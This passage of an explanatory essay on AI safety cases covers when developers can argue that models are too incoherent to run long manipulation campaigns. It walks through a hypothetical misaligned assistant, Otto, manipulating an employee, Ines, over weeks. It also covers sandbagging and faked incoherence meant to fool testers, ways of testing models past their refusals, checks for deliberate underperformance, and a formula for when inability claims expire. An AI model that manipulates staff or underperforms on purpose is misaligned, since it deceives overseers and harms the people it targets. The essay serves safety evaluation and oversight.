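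A developer could try to save money by testing coherence instead of whole campaigns, for example by checking how well a model's actions match its plans, as Dassanayake and colleagues suggest. A model would have to fail more than one contact in five for its chance of completing a 30-contact campaign to be under one in a thousand. If only six contacts mattered, it would have to fail more than two in three of them. Even a model that slipped at every contact would get through all 30 slightly more than one time in a thousand if it could repair 80% of its slips.

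The developer also has to make sure that testers don't mistake refusal for inability. Developers usually train models to avoid manipulating people, so an ordinary version may refuse a task it is able to do. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, giving the model extra training in manipulation, or using prompts that get around its refusals. For a claim about coherence, testers should also supply a good memory system, a written agenda and a scheduler.

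A misaligned model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be especially awkward in a test of manipulation, because fooling the testers is itself manipulation. Incoherence also looks easy to fake, since a model could contradict itself or pretend to forget a name in the second week, and either would look like an ordinary lapse.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe three checks for whether a model is deliberately underperforming, none of which is reliable yet. Testers can vary the setting and the signs that someone is watching, since a model would find it hard to underperform by the same amount everywhere. They can add random noise to the model's weights, which should gradually make an incapable model worse but may at first improve one that is holding back. They can also make the model produce several different attempts, which makes it harder to underperform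 consistently.

The margin covers abilities that the tests missed and those that better tools or further training might add after release. Dassanayake and colleagues also want it to allow for a model's other strengths, because a model that reads people very well might notice Ines's doubts early enough to rescue a poor plan.

Even a sound inability argument is temporary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones would need other arguments, because capabilities would eventually cross the thresholds. The stakes will also be higher by then, so developers need to prepare those other arguments while inability still holds.

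### When the claim expires

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a developer can estimate how long a claim about the best current models will last:

months left = 3.6 × log₂(needed horizon / current horizon)

The current horizon is about 40 hours, and Faisal reports that it doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose a developer has good reason to think that a campaign needs a horizon of 160 hours. That is two doublings away, so the inability claim lasts 7.2 months and expires in the summer of 2027. On the most generous reading, six weeks means 240 hours of full-time work, and the claim lasts just over nine months.

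The campaign against Ines takes about 14 hours of work. If that were the needed horizon, the formula would give about minus five months, so the claim would have expired around the middle of 2026. Even that date is late for safety purposes, because a model whose horizon equals the length of the task already succeeds half the time.

The size of the margin determines how long the claim lasts. At this rate, a fourfold margin lasts about seven months, and a claim meant to last a year needs a tenfold margin. The table shows how much the 7.2-month estimate could change if one of the inputs were wrong.

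| Assumption | Time from 40 to 160 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Doubling every 89 days (METR's rate since 2024) | 5.8 months |
| Doubling every 131 days (METR's rate since 2023) | 8.6 months |
| Doubling every 196 days (METR's rate since 2019) | 12.9 months |
| True current horizon 2.3 times longer | 2.9 months |
| True current horizon 2.3 times shorter | 11.5 months |

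The three METR rates come from METR's January 2026 update, and the factor of 2.3 is the possible systematic error that ErnestScribbler calculated. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day rate is 107 to 161 days, which would turn the 8.6-month figure into a range of about 7 to 10.6 months. A cautious developer would use the earliest plausible date, which is less than three months away on these figures.

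The formula assumes that every doubling is equally hard. The exception Fithian found applies to tasks of half an hour or less, so it shouldn't much distort a step from 40 to 160 hours. However, the data included very few tasks near that length.

A bigger uncertainty is how a model's horizon for software relates to its horizon for influencing people. If the horizon for influence is ten times shorter, the inability claim expires a year later, and if it is a hundred times shorter, two years later. For the 14-hour campaign, the claim would have six or seven months left in the first case and about 18 in the second. In Naam's comparison with real work inside OpenAI and Google, the gap was 33-fold to 41-fold, which is between these two cases. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If the horizon for influence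 grows like the one for real work, it will also take longer to double, and the claim could last for years.

Progress may also be less smooth than the formula implies. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that abilities often appear suddenly in larger models. If a company retested once a year, a single release could take it past the expiry date of its inability claim.

The formula gives a date when the claim that no current model can do something stops holding. A claim about one particular model could last longer, because its weights don't change after release. That claim would fail when someone built a better scaffold for the model or trained it further, and a doubling time can't predict when either will happen. A developer could make the claim conditional, for instance on the assistant having no memory of its own between conversations, and test again whenever a condition changes.

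Once the inability claim expires, the developer has to rely on safeguards. Dassanayake and colleagues describe three kinds, meant to work together. The developer monitors conversations between the AI and its employees for signs of manipulation, controls what information the AI can show them and how, and strengthens its staff and systems against attack. Long campaigns make monitoring difficult. In Ines's company, a monitor would have to compare what Otto said about logging in week two with what it asked for in week six.

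### What developers and governments have committed to

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in giving manipulation its own threshold. Its safety framework uses critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In September 2025, it added one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The definition doesn't specify how many conversations this takes or how long the change must last.

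Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory in March 2026. It described tests with human participants that measure how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI or to a comparison without one, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. This is a good way to test a conversation, but it can't show whether a model would still be following the same plan in week six.

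Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its manipulation level covers people who use a model to manipulate others. Otto has a goal of its own and therefore belongs in the separate section on misalignment, where the company tracks models' stealth and awareness of their situation. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

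OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it as one of four. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It didn't argue that its models were too incoherent to manipulate anyone for long. The April 2025 revision also listed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without guidance, as an area for further research.

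The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess. The code is voluntary, and it doesn't exempt models that fail to stay coherent over long tasks.

None of these positions on manipulation relies on limited coherence. Anthropic has come closest, but its reports that cited models' limits on long tasks were about sabotage. Those inability arguments have quickly become outdated. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4, the subject of the 2025 report, at 101 minutes, and the best models of November 2026 have horizons about 24 times as long.

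Dassanayake and colleagues applied the idea to manipulation, writing in July 2025 that safety cases could rely on inability for the time being. They did not say how long that judgement would hold. At the 3.6-month doubling time, horizons would have grown about 22-fold in the 16 months to November 2026.
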